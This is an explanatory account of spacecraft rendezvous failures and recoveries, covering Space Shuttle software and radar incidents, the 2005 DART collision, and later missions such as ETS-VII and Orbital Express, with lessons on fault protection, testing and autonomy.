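Endeavour began its third approach the next day. The NCC burn went well, but the software's calculation of the Ti burn did not converge, and an alarm appeared. A second attempt also failed, although the same routine had worked 35 times earlier in the mission. Specialists in Mission Control quickly traced the failure to one area of the code but could not tell why it had happened. The crew loaded a fresh copy of the program in case it had become corrupted, but the calculation failed again.

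By then three astronauts were waiting in the airlock, and the Ti burn was approaching. Endeavour did not have enough propellant to delay the burn and still make a fourth approach later in the mission. Mission Control no longer trusted the targeting routine, so it decided to calculate the burns on the ground. It still relied on the Shuttle's computers for estimates of the two spacecraft's positions and velocities, which radar readings had improved.

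Reloading the software had also erased the filter's statistical information about the star tracker and radar readings it had already used. Mission Control therefore ordered a delaying burn and an extra orbit of about 90 minutes, which gave the radar time to improve the estimates again. Crews and controllers had practised this manoeuvre in simulators for years, but none had flown it. Controllers read the later burns to the crew by voice. The crew also tested the onboard routine three more times, and it worked twice and failed once.

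At sunrise the commander reported that the satellite was in the cross hairs of the Shuttle's optical sight. The spacewalkers caught it by hand, fitted the motor and released it, and it eventually reached its working orbit.

Investigators traced the problem to a small piece of shared code that picks the middle of three numbers. Computers can store a number in single precision, with about seven significant digits, or double precision, with about sixteen. One third is 0.3333333 in single precision and 0.3333333333333333 in double, so a program that compares the two finds a small difference even though they represent the same number. The targeting routine supplied one double-precision number and two single-precision ones. For years this did no harm, because the shared code wrongly treated all three as single precision. Programmers discovered that error in 1989, reviewed every use of the code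 and corrected it. The mismatch then surfaced on STS-49, the first rendezvous mission to fly with the correction.

Extensive tests on Shuttle computers and joint simulations with the crew had missed the problem, which appeared only with certain numbers. The investigators also found that only the Ti burn was vulnerable, so the crew could safely have used the onboard software for the later corrections. Mission Control could not have known this at the time, and its caution did little harm.

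An automatic system might well have tried reloading the software too, since a restart is the usual fix for a malfunctioning program. But reloading helps only when the running copy is damaged, and on Endeavour the fault was in the software's design, so the fresh copy contained it as well.

### STS-32: a radar limit that people had forgotten

In January 1990, the Shuttle Columbia went to collect the Long Duration Exposure Facility, a large satellite that had been testing materials in space since 1984. The loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986 had delayed the satellite's return, and it was now only a few weeks from falling into the atmosphere.

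Columbia's radar locked on to the satellite from about 45 kilometres away. Polites (1998), in *An Assessment of the Technology of Automated Rendezvous and Capture in Space*, gives the radar's range as 22 kilometres for a target with no transponder to answer its signal. The procedures were written for a lock-on only after the NCC burn, but the readings looked good, and Mission Control asked the crew to use them.

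The distance then grew for a time, and the radar passed a limit that nobody on the team knew about. Beyond it, the timing of the radar's pulses introduced an error into the measured distance and closing speed, and this error grew with distance. The signal stayed strong enough to seem normal. Such a fault is difficult for a navigation filter, which is designed for sensor errors that vary around the true value. If the filter gives a reading a weight of 0.8, as in the earlier example of a laser rangefinder, an error of 100 metres moves the estimate by 80 metres. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the next faulty reading looks more plausible than it should.

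The filter rejected two readings of closing speed, and Mission Control then told the crew to stop using the radar's distance and speed readings. By then the estimate was already less accurate. The software calculated an NCC burn 1.2 metres per second larger than expected, and the crew carried it out. Columbia missed the planned position for its next burn by about 9 kilometres and made its final approach too fast. The crew braked harder, reached the satellite within a minute of the predicted time and captured it normally.

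People recovered the approach, but they had also helped cause the problem. Mission Control chose to use the radar earlier than the procedures specified, and the team went ahead with a burn that differed from the forecast. Goodman reports that the star tracker alone would have given a satisfactory answer.

The radar's designers had known about the limit since the late 1970s or early 1980s, but no one had put it in the procedures. Shuttle staff knew the distance to which NASA had certified the radar and the much longer distance at which it could hold a signal. The limit lay between those distances, and investigators learned of it only when they contacted a design engineer who had retired several years earlier. NASA then changed its procedures and training to keep crews from using the radar beyond the limit, and checked whether it had lost any other knowledge about the radar.

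### Five other incidents

The earliest of the seven problems, on STS-41B in February 1984, was mechanical. Challenger released a balloon as a target for the Shuttle's first rendezvous demonstration. The crew saw that its casing had failed to open and the balloon had inflated inside and burst. They steered clear of the debris, and NASA cancelled the demonstration. The manufacturer had used the wrong crimping tool on a cord connection, which came apart before it could trigger the charge meant to open the casing. Goodman's remedy was stricter quality control and a more robust connection. Two months later, the next Shuttle mission completed its rendezvous.

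The repair after STS-49 led to another failure. Besides correcting the mismatch, programmers had added code to help the targeting calculation converge. On 8 September 1993, four days before the launch of STS-51, the calculation failed in a simulation with astronauts and Mission Control. Goodman reproduced the failure on a Shuttle flight computer, and by the afternoon before launch the investigators had traced it to a rare numerical condition in the new code. They gave the crew a workaround. The crew never needed it, and programmers corrected the code after the flight.

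Before STS-59 in April 1994, a flight controller noticed in a simulation that some very slow turns were taking the wrong amount of time. To keep a mapping radar aligned, the Shuttle had to turn 8 degrees at 0.003 degrees per second, which should take about 44 minutes. One turn planned for 31 minutes took 62, and another finished ten minutes early. The software kept a running total of the angle in single precision, which has a fixed number of digits, so a larger total left fewer digits for small changes. Above 256 degrees, this loss of precision made the slow turns inaccurate. The problem had never mattered in 13 years of faster manoeuvres. Programmers made the total reset at 180 degrees, and the turns worked in flight.

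On STS-69 in September 1995, Endeavour used 4.3 times the predicted propellant in its NCC burn and missed the next planned position by about 1.8 kilometres. It still recovered its target, a solar observatory. Mission Control wrote new procedures in time for a second satellite retrieval on the same flight, which went normally. The problem came from a limitation in a method that engineers had devised for Apollo in the 1960s and NASA had adopted for the Shuttle in 1977. Early Shuttle staff knew of the limitation but had not passed that knowledge on, and 18 rendezvous missions had flown without encountering it.

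The last incident occurred in June 1998, after Discovery had left the Russian space station Mir on STS-91. NASA was testing a satellite-navigation receiver, and one of the Shuttle's computers regularly sent it a fresh estimate of position and velocity. The receiver restarted just as the computer signalled an update, so it missed the signal and never acknowledged it. The computer kept waiting for the acknowledgement and sent no further updates. The old estimate grew less accurate for about eight hours, until the calculations failed. A flood of error messages then blocked the data that another computer needed to choose an antenna, so that computer kept selecting one for a relay satellite hidden behind the Earth.

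Mission Control lost contact with Discovery while the crew slept. Patchy communication returned after 30 minutes, and the relay link after 39. Controllers then chose the antennas by hand, and when the crew woke, they switched to another computer and turned the receiver off. Although the receiver was not steering the Shuttle at the time, its fault had spread through three systems. Engineers corrected each step that had let the fault spread, so that a missing reply could no longer stop the updates and error messages would not displace essential data.

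### Could the Shuttle have coped alone?

The people on these missions had to detect a problem, limit the harm, find the cause and prevent a recurrence. An onboard system needs to do only the first two to survive the incident. The table sorts the seven incidents by whether a response prepared before launch could have been enough.

| Mission | A possible onboard response | Would it have been enough? |
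|---|---|---|
| STS-41B, 1984 | Move away if the target breaks up | Yes for safety, but the demonstration was lost |
| STS-32, 1990 | Ignore radar readings beyond the reliable distance | Yes, if the software had contained the limit |
| STS-91, 1998 | Repeat an unanswered message; try other antennas | Yes |
| STS-49, 1992 | Delay the approach and use a second targeting program | Probably, if the Shuttle had carried one |
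| STS-51, 1993 | Switch to another way of calculating the burn | Probably, for the same reason |
| STS-69, 1995 | Stop a burn that uses far too much propellant | Partly, since the Shuttle would still be off course |
| STS-59, 1994 | Stop a turn that takes the wrong time | Partly, since the radar data would still suffer |

Most of these responses are simple, which suggests that the Shuttle needed less human ingenuity in flight than the stories imply. Even on STS-49, people had practised the delay and the ground calculation in advance. An onboard system would only have had to detect that it had no answer and switch to another method, without diagnosing the precision error.

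But such a list is much easier to write after an investigation than before a flight. On STS-32, nobody knew that the software needed a distance limit. Engineers would have to prepare for many faults that never occur to cover the few that do, and each response adds code that can fail. The failure before STS-51 came from code meant to make the calculation more reliable.

Programming a spacecraft to respond to symptoms is more promising than programming it to respond to particular causes. It can watch for a calculation that fails to produce an answer, sensors that disagree or a long gap in communication with Earth, whatever the cause. This approach might have worked on STS-49 or STS-91. It would have been less certain to work on STS-32, where the radar signal looked normal and the filter rejected only two readings before the burn.

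### Goodman's lessons

Much of Goodman's advice concerns work on the ground before launch. He urges programmes to record how a sensor behaves both within and beyond its certified limits, and to preserve the reasoning behind old software. The forgotten limits on STS-32 and STS-69 show why these records are needed. Before STS-91, testers found a problem in the software that supported the receiver, but the programme did not deal with it properly.

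He is also wary of improving software that already works, and thinks programmes should change critical software only for an identifiable benefit. He recommends testing any change inside a repeating calculation over the full range of numbers, including ones that no planned mission would use. Equipment with a good record elsewhere needs the same care. The receiver on STS-91 had worked well in military aviation, and NASA had planned to rely on it from 1999. But its software needed 93 more changes after that flight before NASA certified it in August 2002.

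The advice helped on STS-95 in November 1998. After reading two magazine articles in late 1997, Shuttle navigation staff had studied how disturbances in the upper atmosphere can disrupt satellite-navigation signals, although they had never seen the effect on the Shuttle. When a flight controller noticed noisy readings during the mission, the team could quickly identify the cause and establish that it was harmless.

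Goodman accepts that no amount of testing will find every fault, and warns that successful flights can create a false sense of security. So he wants teams trained to devise solutions during a mission, and backup procedures ready for any software whose failure could end the mission. The second recommendation also applies to uncrewed spacecraft, if engineers can write the procedures as software.

### A spacecraft designed around people

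Goodman's cases are a poor test of whether rendezvous needs people, because he chose incidents that ended well on a spacecraft with people always available. They cannot show how often human judgement fails, or what happens when nobody can step in, as when navigation errors led to the DART collision in 2005.

The Shuttle also needed people partly because of how NASA had built it. Goodman records in *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations of the Space Shuttle* that early planners, in studies from 1970 and 1971, assumed the Shuttle would be capable of autonomous rendezvous. NASA then settled much of the design before it understood the difficulties, and rendezvous competed for money with more urgent problems such as engines and heat protection.

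Thruster exhaust was the most serious difficulty. The Shuttle's main steering thrusters each produced about 3,900 newtons, enough to set a small satellite tumbling as the Shuttle braked beside it. Concern about the exhaust had begun by 1973, but senior managers did not learn the scale of the problem until 1977, too late to redesign the thrusters. NASA changed the flight-control software and developed new ways for pilots to approach. Goodman and Brazzel credit such manual methods with "simple, robust, and fault tolerant operations", but they note that these methods required decades of extra planning, simulation and training.

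Polites contrasts Russia's standard, mainly automated docking with an American approach that tailored each mission and needed far more labour. Automation was therefore possible in the same period, but the comparison is uneven because Russian spacecraft usually flew to a station with matching equipment, whereas the Shuttle also visited satellites that had no navigation aids and had not been designed for retrieval. NASA did consider automating the Shuttle's approaches. Rue and Zimmer, who described such work at the Johnson Space Center, expected automation to reduce the crew's workload and the support needed from the ground.

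According to Goodman and Brazzel, rendezvous is harder to automate than launch partly because it takes much longer. A Shuttle reached orbit in about eight and a half minutes, so the responses to a fault had to be largely scripted. A rendezvous lasts hours or days, so many more kinds of problems can arise, but people also have time to investigate them and devise a solution. Designers who can count on that time have less reason to prepare every response in advance.

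The hardest part of these missions to replace with software is the capture by hand on STS-49, which people devised in a day after the planned method had failed twice. The planned method also depended on an astronaut, who had to hold a bar against a satellite that was not built to be caught. The incidents show that people were indispensable to the Shuttle as NASA designed it, but not that every rendezvous needs them. A spacecraft without that help would need substitutes from the start, such as a second onboard way to calculate a burn and a target it can grasp. Goodman and Brazzel conclude that manual work-arounds are not an option for vehicles that must be autonomous or fly with small crews.

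## Why did the DART spacecraft hit its target in 2005?

On 15 April 2005, NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART), an uncrewed spacecraft. People on Earth could not intervene during its flight. DART had 24 hours to find a small military satellite called MUBLCOM, manoeuvre around it and leave. It found the satellite but collided with it at about walking pace. A few minutes later, less than 11 hours into the flight, it began its programmed departure.

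People on the ground did not know about the collision at the time. According to *Fender Bender*, a news report published soon afterwards, NASA received only limited data during the flight. NASA confirmed the contact from military tracking and a closer look at the flight records. FlightGlobal reported that the collision had shifted the satellite's orbit by 5.5 to 9.5 kilometres, but both spacecraft survived.

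Scott Croomes, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, led the four-and-a-half-month investigation. SpaceNews (2006) reported that NASA withheld his board's 70-page report because of US export rules on sensitive technology. The fullest public account is NASA's ten-page summary, *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

### The planned approach

Orbital Sciences, an American company, built DART, its target MUBLCOM and the Pegasus rocket that launched DART. The rocket's fourth stage stayed attached and formed the rear half of the spacecraft. DART weighed 362 kilograms, nearly eight times as much as MUBLCOM. MUBLCOM was an easy target in some respects because it did not manoeuvre, carried reflectors for DART's sensor and had a working Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver.

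*Video-Guidance Design for the DART Rendezvous Mission*, written before the flight by the Orbital engineers Ruth and Tracy, describes how navigation would change as DART approached its target satellite. At long range, the software would compare the GPS positions of the two spacecraft. Within several hundred metres, it would also use the satellite's direction, measured by an optical instrument called the Advanced Video Guidance Sensor. Within about 200 metres, the sensor would also measure distance, far more accurately than GPS could.

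The sensor lit the satellite first with a laser colour that its reflectors returned, then with one they absorbed. Subtracting the second picture from the first left little but the reflectors, whose pattern gave the satellite's distance and orientation. In a simpler "spot" mode, the sensor reported only the directions of bright points. eoPortal's *DART* lists the manoeuvres planned to follow, including holds at 15 and 5 metres, a flight around the satellite and a practice collision-avoidance manoeuvre.

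DART could not receive commands. Its designers thought this fitted the mission's purpose of demonstrating autonomy, and NASA promised a mission "without human intervention" in its press kit. The plan worked for the first eight hours, and DART reached a point about 40 kilometres behind the satellite and 7.5 kilometres below it. Ground operators had already noticed something odd in the navigation data. When DART began its close approach, they saw it using much more propellant than expected and realised that the mission would probably end early. They could not intervene, whereas Mission Control had been able to tell the Shuttle crew on STS-32 to stop using a misleading radar.

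### A fault that kept restarting itself

DART's navigation filter reset itself whenever its predicted position differed too much from the measured one. The summary does not explain what caused the first large difference, but it does explain why the resets never stopped:

1. The reset discarded the software's estimate and began a new one from the main GPS receiver's readings, including its velocity.
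2. That velocity was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so the predicted position began to drift away from the measured one.
3. The filter corrected the drift too weakly to stop it.
4. The difference reached the limit again, and the software reset.

This happened about once every three minutes throughout the mission. The size of the problem follows from simple arithmetic:

position error = velocity error × time = 0.6 metres per second × 180 seconds = 108 metres

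The figure of 108 metres is only a rough guide to the scale of the fault, because the calculation leaves out the filter's partial correction of the error between resets. An error of that size hardly matters 40 kilometres from the satellite, but at 200 metres it is more than half the remaining distance.

The weak correction came from the filter's gain, the weight K that it gives each measurement. Engineers had lowered DART's gain late in development, so the software relied more on its own predictions. Suppose a simple filter takes one reading a second and corrects only position. A velocity error of 0.6 metres per second adds 0.6 metres to the gap between prediction and measurement every second, while the filter removes K times the gap. The gap stops growing when the two amounts are equal:

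final gap = 0.6 metres ÷ K

The gap settles at 6 metres if K is 0.1, but grows towards 60 metres if K is 0.01. With a reset limit of 30 metres, this error would never reset the first filter but would reset the second repeatedly. These values are invented and DART's filter was more elaborate, but the board found the same effect in DART's own test data. The original, higher gain would have broken the cycle of resets.

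The GPS receiver was therefore only part of the problem. DART's written requirements allowed for a velocity error of up to 2 metres per second in either direction, but the navigation software could not handle the actual error, which was less than a third of that.

Each reset changed the software's estimate of DART's motion, and the thrusters fired to correct errors that were partly imaginary. DART made these corrections continually. A guidance method that used a few planned burns would have coped better with an unsteady estimate. According to Ruth and Tracy, the close-range thrusters could change DART's speed by a total of about 40 metres per second. Cancelling a false speed of 0.6 metres per second would use 1.5% of that. Twenty such corrections an hour, one for each reset, would use 30%, so the thrusters would run out of propellant in a little over three hours.

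The software also overestimated how fast DART was using its nitrogen propellant, and registered the supply as exhausted with about 30% still in the tank. The board calculated that the remaining gas would have extended the mission by only minutes, not long enough to complete its objectives.

### The missed waypoint

DART could still have recovered an accurate position if its optical sensor had started measuring distance. To trigger this, the spacecraft had to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, located 200 metres behind the satellite. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor stayed in spot mode and DART kept moving towards the satellite.

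*DART AVGS Performance*, by Howard and Bryan, two NASA engineers who worked on the sensor, explains that the software used its GPS-based position estimate to decide when to switch to the sensor. So the sensor, which could have corrected the estimate, would start only if the estimate was already good. An uncorrected velocity error of 0.6 metres per second produces a position error of 6.3 metres in 10.5 seconds. A looser condition, such as being anywhere within 200 metres of the satellite, would probably have worked, because even the faulty estimate put DART only 130 metres away at impact.

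The designers had prepared for large GPS errors in another part of the approach. If the sensor could not find the satellite, DART would turn in a spiral to search for it, then move 50 to 100 metres sideways and search again. But the sensor did find the satellite, and its direction readings became more accurate as DART approached. This made a collision more likely, because DART could now aim straight at the satellite without an accurate measurement of the distance to it.

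The sensor's pictures contained some of the missing information. Near the end of the approach, reflectors on different parts of MUBLCOM appeared as separate spots. Howard and Bryan describe how engineers later used the spacing between the spots to reconstruct DART's path and calculate a collision speed of about 1.4 metres per second, close to the board's figure of 1.5. DART's software did not use the spacing this way during the flight.

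### Why collision avoidance failed

DART's collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before the impact. It used the same estimate of position and speed as the guidance system, and by the time of the collision that estimate was badly wrong.

| At the moment of impact | Software's estimate | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the satellite | 130 metres | None |
| Relative motion | Moving away at 0.3 metres per second | Closing at 1.5 metres per second |

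If DART closed at a steady 1.5 metres per second, it was about 125 metres away when the system activated, 83 seconds before the collision. Moving 10 metres aside in that time takes a sideways speed of only 0.12 metres per second, and the tank held ample gas for that. DART also had an accurate direction to the satellite, but the system could not choose an effective manoeuvre because it lacked a correct distance and closing speed.

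A safety system offers little protection against bad data if it uses the same data as the system it guards. Suppose navigation goes badly wrong on one approach in 100, and a safety check also fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both occur on one approach in 10,000. If the check relies on the same navigation estimate, a single error can make both fail, and the risk stays close to one in 100.

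Dennehy, Lebsock and West, in *GN&C Engineering Best Practices For Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems*, use DART as an example of what to avoid when two spacecraft meet. For fault protection, they rule out using a sensor to monitor a control loop that depends on the same sensor. They also warn that faulty readings can trap software in an endless cycle of resets. Prokop (2023), NASA's technical fellow for software, describes a related weakness called common-cause failure. Running identical software on several computers protects against one of them breaking, but an error in the software will normally affect them all at once.

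The board recommended that future rendezvous spacecraft carry a collision-avoidance sensor completely independent of their main navigation sensors. The extra sensor adds weight and cost, and a false alarm could interrupt a good approach. But a spacecraft that backs away unnecessarily can usually try again, while a collision may destroy both vehicles.

### What the tests missed

DART had passed some demanding tests. In one series, engineers connected the real optical sensor to a DART flight computer, while a robot moved a model of the satellite in response to the computer's thruster commands. Howard and Bryan report that the system completed its approach successfully in trials that included lost sensor signals and collision-avoidance manoeuvres. These tests gave good evidence about the sensor, which worked in flight in every mode that DART used. Heaton, Howard and Pinson report in *Orbital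 Express AVGS Validation and Calibration for Automated Rendezvous* that the same type of sensor later performed about ten times better than its specification on Orbital Express, a US military demonstration in 2007.

The simulations were misleading about the fault, which lay in how the software handled GPS data. Programmers had changed the reset so that it took its starting velocity directly from the main GPS receiver. They documented the change poorly, and most of the team thought the software never used the receiver's velocity reading. The people testing the receiver therefore saw no need to correct its known velocity error or to include that error in the simulated receiver. The simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly, so resets in simulation started from an accurate value.

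The gain change followed the discovery of another mistake. After most of the tests with real hardware, engineers found that a simulation model left out a unit conversion. They corrected it and then lowered the gain to improve DART's simulated performance near the satellite. With the launch approaching, they did not test the new setting adequately on the flight hardware and software. The board concluded that proper testing would have exposed the problem. The test would have needed the real receiver or an accurate model of it, because a perfect velocity reading would have hidden the weakness again.

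Similarly, the team analysed what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it kept working and gave slightly wrong readings. Columbia's radar had failed in that way on STS-32. The board asked NASA to analyse degraded performance as well as complete failures, and to check simulation models as rigorously as the flight software they are used to test.

### How the project let the faults through

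NASA chose DART in 2001 as a cheap, high-risk experiment, proposed at $47 million. Under the contract, the government bought only the data from the flight, set broad requirements and left most design decisions to Orbital Sciences. DART continued after two of the programmes it belonged to had ended. By 2004 NASA was treating it as the first flight demonstration for its new plans to explore the Moon and Mars. By launch the cost had reached $110 million, partly because NASA had begun counting its own staff's salaries.

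NASA had become much less willing to see the mission fail, but the project had not adjusted its approach to risk to match. The design could not tolerate even one fault. NASA's oversight team might have found some of the problems, but project managers had decided that its job did not include examining raw test data or independently testing some components. The contractor missed the undersized sphere in its own reviews.

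Inexperience made this worse. The design team rejected advice from specialists because it thought following it would be risky. Croomes told reporters that the specialists "were available and being paid for." He also said that export rules had made it hard for Orbital to talk freely with Surrey Satellite Technology, the British company that supplied the GPS receiver. The summary refers to "perceived restrictions" and recommends better training in the rules, which suggests that the team may have been more cautious than the law required.

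The board wanted NASA to use this kind of open call for proposals only for the early concept of a complex, high-priority mission, and to control the later design through detailed specifications. The exploration office at NASA Headquarters replied that such calls could still produce good flight experiments if independent experts reviewed the concept and managers were rigorous.

The accident gives each side some support. A detailed specification would not have been enough, because DART already had a clear requirement for velocity errors and nobody noticed that the design failed to meet it. But the hands-off contract left important choices to a team without the necessary experience. NASA's safety office instead blamed a failure to follow NASA's existing engineering standards, and thought the board had said too little about the dangers of reusing Pegasus software.

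### Did autonomy fail?

Some companies and agencies planning similar missions quickly concluded from the collision that people should stay involved in controlling the spacecraft. "We always have a man in the loop," an executive of Orbital Recovery, a London company developing satellite-servicing craft, told SpaceNews in May 2005. There is a good case for this view, because operators saw signs of trouble before the close approach began, and a single command to stay away could have prevented the collision. Steering DART from the ground in its last 83 seconds would have been much harder, particularly because it was sending down so little data.

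Another explanation is that DART had too little useful autonomy. It operated without outside control but had little ability to judge its own situation. Its software came largely from the Pegasus rocket and followed a timed sequence of fixed commands. That suits a launch, but the board found that the software could not adapt to unexpected readings in orbit. DART fell short of both requirements that Reesman and Rogers (2018) give for truly autonomous rendezvous in *Getting in Your Space*: a robust way of processing sensor data, and a set of safety rules backed by responses to faults.

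This explanation fits the evidence better, but if every spacecraft that fails is judged not to have been truly autonomous, no accident can count against autonomy. NASA presented DART as an autonomous mission, and *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) still lists it among the field's failures. More adaptable software would not necessarily have prevented the collision either. Even a sophisticated planner would have had no reason to brake if it estimated that the satellite was 130 metres away and receding.

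DART needed a way to detect that its navigation estimate was unreliable, and a simple rule would have been enough. The navigation software was resetting about 20 times an hour long before the spacecraft neared its target. An instruction to stay at the 40-kilometre point after, say, three resets in an hour would have kept DART away from MUBLCOM. DART would then have missed its close-range objectives, but it met none of them anyway.

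## How did later demonstration missions fail and recover?

DART's software never established that its navigation was wrong. On several other demonstration flights, the spacecraft detected a fault and moved out of danger, and people on the ground then found a way to continue. Moving out of danger means reaching a state in which further harm is unlikely, such as a steady position well clear of the target. A spacecraft may have only seconds to do this, while its operators often have days or weeks to find a way around the fault and try again.

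### ETS-VII: a docking three weeks late

Japan's Engineering Test Satellite No. 7 (ETS-VII) encountered both problems seven years before DART. It consisted of a 2.5-tonne chaser satellite and a 0.4-tonne target satellite, launched together in November 1997. On 7 July 1998 the chaser released the target, and the two separated by up to 2 metres before docking again automatically within 20 minutes (Oda 2001, *ETS-VII*).

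For the second experiment, the two satellites separated to about 500 metres. As the chaser returned, several of its thrusters malfunctioned, and its fault protection broke off the approach as designed. Several more attempts failed. The engineers had a deadline because the target carried only enough nitrogen gas to hold itself steady for a few weeks. Within a week they had rewritten the chaser's guidance software to avoid the faulty thrusters, and the satellites docked three weeks after they had separated.

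The new software replaced each missing push with a combination of pushes from healthy thrusters. Suppose a failed thruster used to push forward with 10 newtons, and two healthy ones point 45 degrees to either side of that direction. If each fires at 7.07 newtons, their sideways pushes cancel and the forward parts add up:

forward push = 2 × 7.07 × cos 45° = 10 newtons

The two thrusters together produce 14.1 newtons to achieve this, so the manoeuvre uses about 41% more propellant. Oda, an engineer at Japan's space agency, attributes the quick repair to a simulator the team had kept on the ground, which reproduced the onboard control system. The satellite's designers had also made its software replaceable in orbit.

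ETS-VII's fault protection had done much worse on the third day after launch. The software misclassified noise in a motion sensor's data as a rapid turn and switched from the wheels that normally steadied the satellite to the thrusters. After that, it ran only simplified checks, because its designers had planned for a single failure. The Earth sensors, which the satellite used to determine which way it was pointing, also switched off. Nobody established why, and the simplified checks didn't detect it. The control software treated the invalid readings as a large pointing error and fired the thrusters to correct it, which set the satellite spinning a few times a minute.

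At the time, the satellite could communicate with Japanese ground stations on only six of its 16 daily orbits, for 5 to 10 minutes each. Controllers discovered the spin early on a Sunday morning, at the start of the day's last contact, with the next more than half a day away. Other countries' space agencies lent their antennas and restored the link within three hours. Controllers switched the Earth sensor back on, and the satellite was working normally about six hours after the accident. This time, people had to make the satellite safe as well as restart the mission.

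### XSS-11: close approaches without contact

The US Air Force's XSS-11, a small inspection satellite, reached orbit on 11 April 2005, four days before DART. Its onboard mission manager software planned its activities and guided its approaches. *Autonomous Approach Rendezvous and Docking Design* records that the satellite met the spent upper stage of its own rocket and operated for more than a year.

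Naasz, Zimpfer and colleagues report in *Flight Dynamics and GN&C for Spacecraft Servicing Missions* that XSS-11 used a scanning laser to closely approach that stage several times, as well as at least one other object. None of these objects carried reflectors for the laser, which made navigation harder than DART's. But XSS-11 never tried to capture anything, so it could keep a margin that a docking spacecraft has to give up. Draper Laboratory supplied the mission managers for both XSS-11 and Orbital Express.

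### Orbital Express: trouble from the start

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran Orbital Express, a $300 million demonstration of satellite servicing. Boeing built the servicing craft, ASTRO, which weighed about 1,100 kilograms, and Ball Aerospace built NextSat, the 224-kilogram satellite it would service. The two were launched in March 2007, joined together.

Technicians had incorrectly fitted one of ASTRO's momentum wheels, which help control a satellite's orientation. NextSat, the satellite ASTRO was meant to service, had to keep the joined pair steady, with ASTRO's solar panels facing the Sun, until engineers could send up corrected software. According to SpaceNews (2007), the mission might have failed at the outset if the two had launched separately.

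ASTRO first flew free on 5 May. It backed 10 metres away from NextSat, held its position for an hour and a half, then returned and captured NextSat within two minutes of the predicted time. It used about half the propellant set aside for the exercise. Boeing's programme manager, Bob Friend, stressed in domain-b's *Orbital Express system achieves full spacecraft autonomy* (2007) that one command from the ground had started the whole sequence. DARPA's rules allowed controllers only to monitor such flights and override the spacecraft if necessary.

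### A computer failure at ten metres

In the next exercise, on 11 May, ASTRO moved out to about 30 metres and then returned to 10 metres. While it was holding there, its sensor computer failed. That computer combined readings from the cameras, the laser rangefinder and the video guidance sensor, a version of the one on DART. According to a DARPA statement in *DARPA’s Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly* (Cowing, 2007), fault protection reacted immediately and put ASTRO on an abort trajectory to a hold point 120 metres from NextSat.

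*Computer problem interrupts satellite servicing demo* (Clark, 2007) quotes DARPA's spokeswoman as saying that the software's priority "above all else" was to avoid a collision. The design made this possible because the computer that failed served the sensors and was separate from ASTRO's main flight computer, which kept working. The fault was also easy to detect because vital data had disappeared, whereas on DART plausible numbers had continued to arrive and the collision-avoidance system had accepted them.

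ASTRO was supposed to stay at the hold point while controllers investigated, but the computer fault recurred several times. ASTRO also lost its measurements of NextSat's relative position, because the two were farther apart than the exercise had allowed for. While the ground team was responding, the control software went into free drift, in which a spacecraft stops firing its thrusters to hold position, and the satellites coasted apart.

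Two spacecraft stay together in orbit without thrust only if their orbits take the same time. A higher orbit takes longer, so a chaser that is slightly above its target falls behind. For nearly circular orbits, the rule is:

drift per orbit ≈ 3π × height difference

A chaser orbiting 20 metres higher than its target therefore falls behind by about 190 metres on every orbit. At this altitude a spacecraft completes about 15 orbits a day, so the chaser falls nearly 3 kilometres behind each day. Ted Molczan, an amateur observer who tracked the pair from Toronto, estimated that they were about a mile apart on the Saturday and three miles apart by the Sunday. ASTRO was safe from a collision, but each day of drifting made the return harder.

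### Bringing the two satellites back together

DARPA had planned to increase the distances in stages, an approach its managers called "crawl-walk-run". Now the team had to attempt a rendezvous over several kilometres, weeks early and with a broken sensor computer.

ASTRO carried a spare computer as cargo so that the robotic arm could practise replacing it, and the spare also worked as part of the spacecraft. Controllers switched to it and spent several days planning the return. They considered using the guidance sensor's "spot" mode to find NextSat's direction from far away, but ASTRO's navigation filter could not accept that kind of data.

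The satellites were apart for eight days, at distances of 1 to 6 kilometres. People worked out how to make a rendezvous possible. Howard, Heaton and colleagues report in *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor* that NextSat's reflectors faced ASTRO earlier during the return than originally planned, and that the sensor locked on to them at 150 metres, although ground tests had gone no farther than 100. It then served as the main sensor for an autonomous approach and docking.

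Investigators found where in the computer the fault had occurred and which process had hung up, but never learned why. "We're still a bit mystified," said Fred Kennedy, DARPA's programme manager (Clark 2007, *Satellite in-space servicing demo mission a success*). The original computer showed no more signs of trouble, but the team kept using the spare for the rest of the mission. As on STS-49, operators could work round a fault without explaining it, as long as they had another way to do the same job.

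### What the sensor tests had missed

The guidance sensor performed better than its specification, but flight exposed problems that years of testing had not. When NextSat was far away, many stray points of light could get into the program that recognised its reflectors. The program then took too long and missed its deadline for answering another processor. The sensor team wrote and tested a fix on the ground but decided not to upload it, because the error occurred only beyond 70 metres.

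Lighting was another surprise, because it had never caused problems for the sensor's predecessors in flight. This sensor's lens blurred the image slightly. When the sunlit Earth was behind NextSat, the glare spread over the edges of two reflectors and made them look smaller. Glare from a shiny white antenna partly hid another reflector. These effects appeared at 100 metres or more, and the ground tests had gone no farther than 100 metres.

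Howard and colleagues write that nearly every new test uncovered a previously unknown problem. For example, testing showed that the flight sensor's lens behaved differently from the one in the development model: for every degree that the target moved across the picture, the sensor reported 1.05 degrees. That error of 0.05 degrees was already above the permitted 0.033, so the engineers measured the distortion and corrected for it. The unmeasured region beyond 100 metres looked unimportant before launch because no exercise needed the sensor there, but the recovery later required the sensor to work at that range.

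### What Orbital Express achieved

After the satellites rejoined, the team stopped free-flying exercises for four weeks to analyse the data and prepare fixes. On 16 June ASTRO backed off to 120 metres, flew around NextSat and captured it, using only its onboard cameras and guidance sensor, as SpaceRef's *Orbital Express Status 17 June 2007* (2007) reports. The unplanned long-range return had also covered some goals set for later flights, so the team cut the planned rendezvous exercises from seven to five.

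It then added a sixth. In July ASTRO moved more than 400 kilometres away from NextSat, losing sight of it at 310 kilometres. Controllers sent ASTRO an approximate position for NextSat from the US military's tracking network. ASTRO then found the satellite with its own sensors and closed to within a kilometre, but did not dock again.

In *Orbital Express Program Summary*, Leinz (2012) counts 15 propellant transfers and eight transfers of a battery or computer. He reports that the mission met all 23 requirements and 25 of 26 goals. Leinz worked for Boeing, the main contractor, but Kennedy also said that the mission had met all its success criteria, which he had not expected on the mission's first day.

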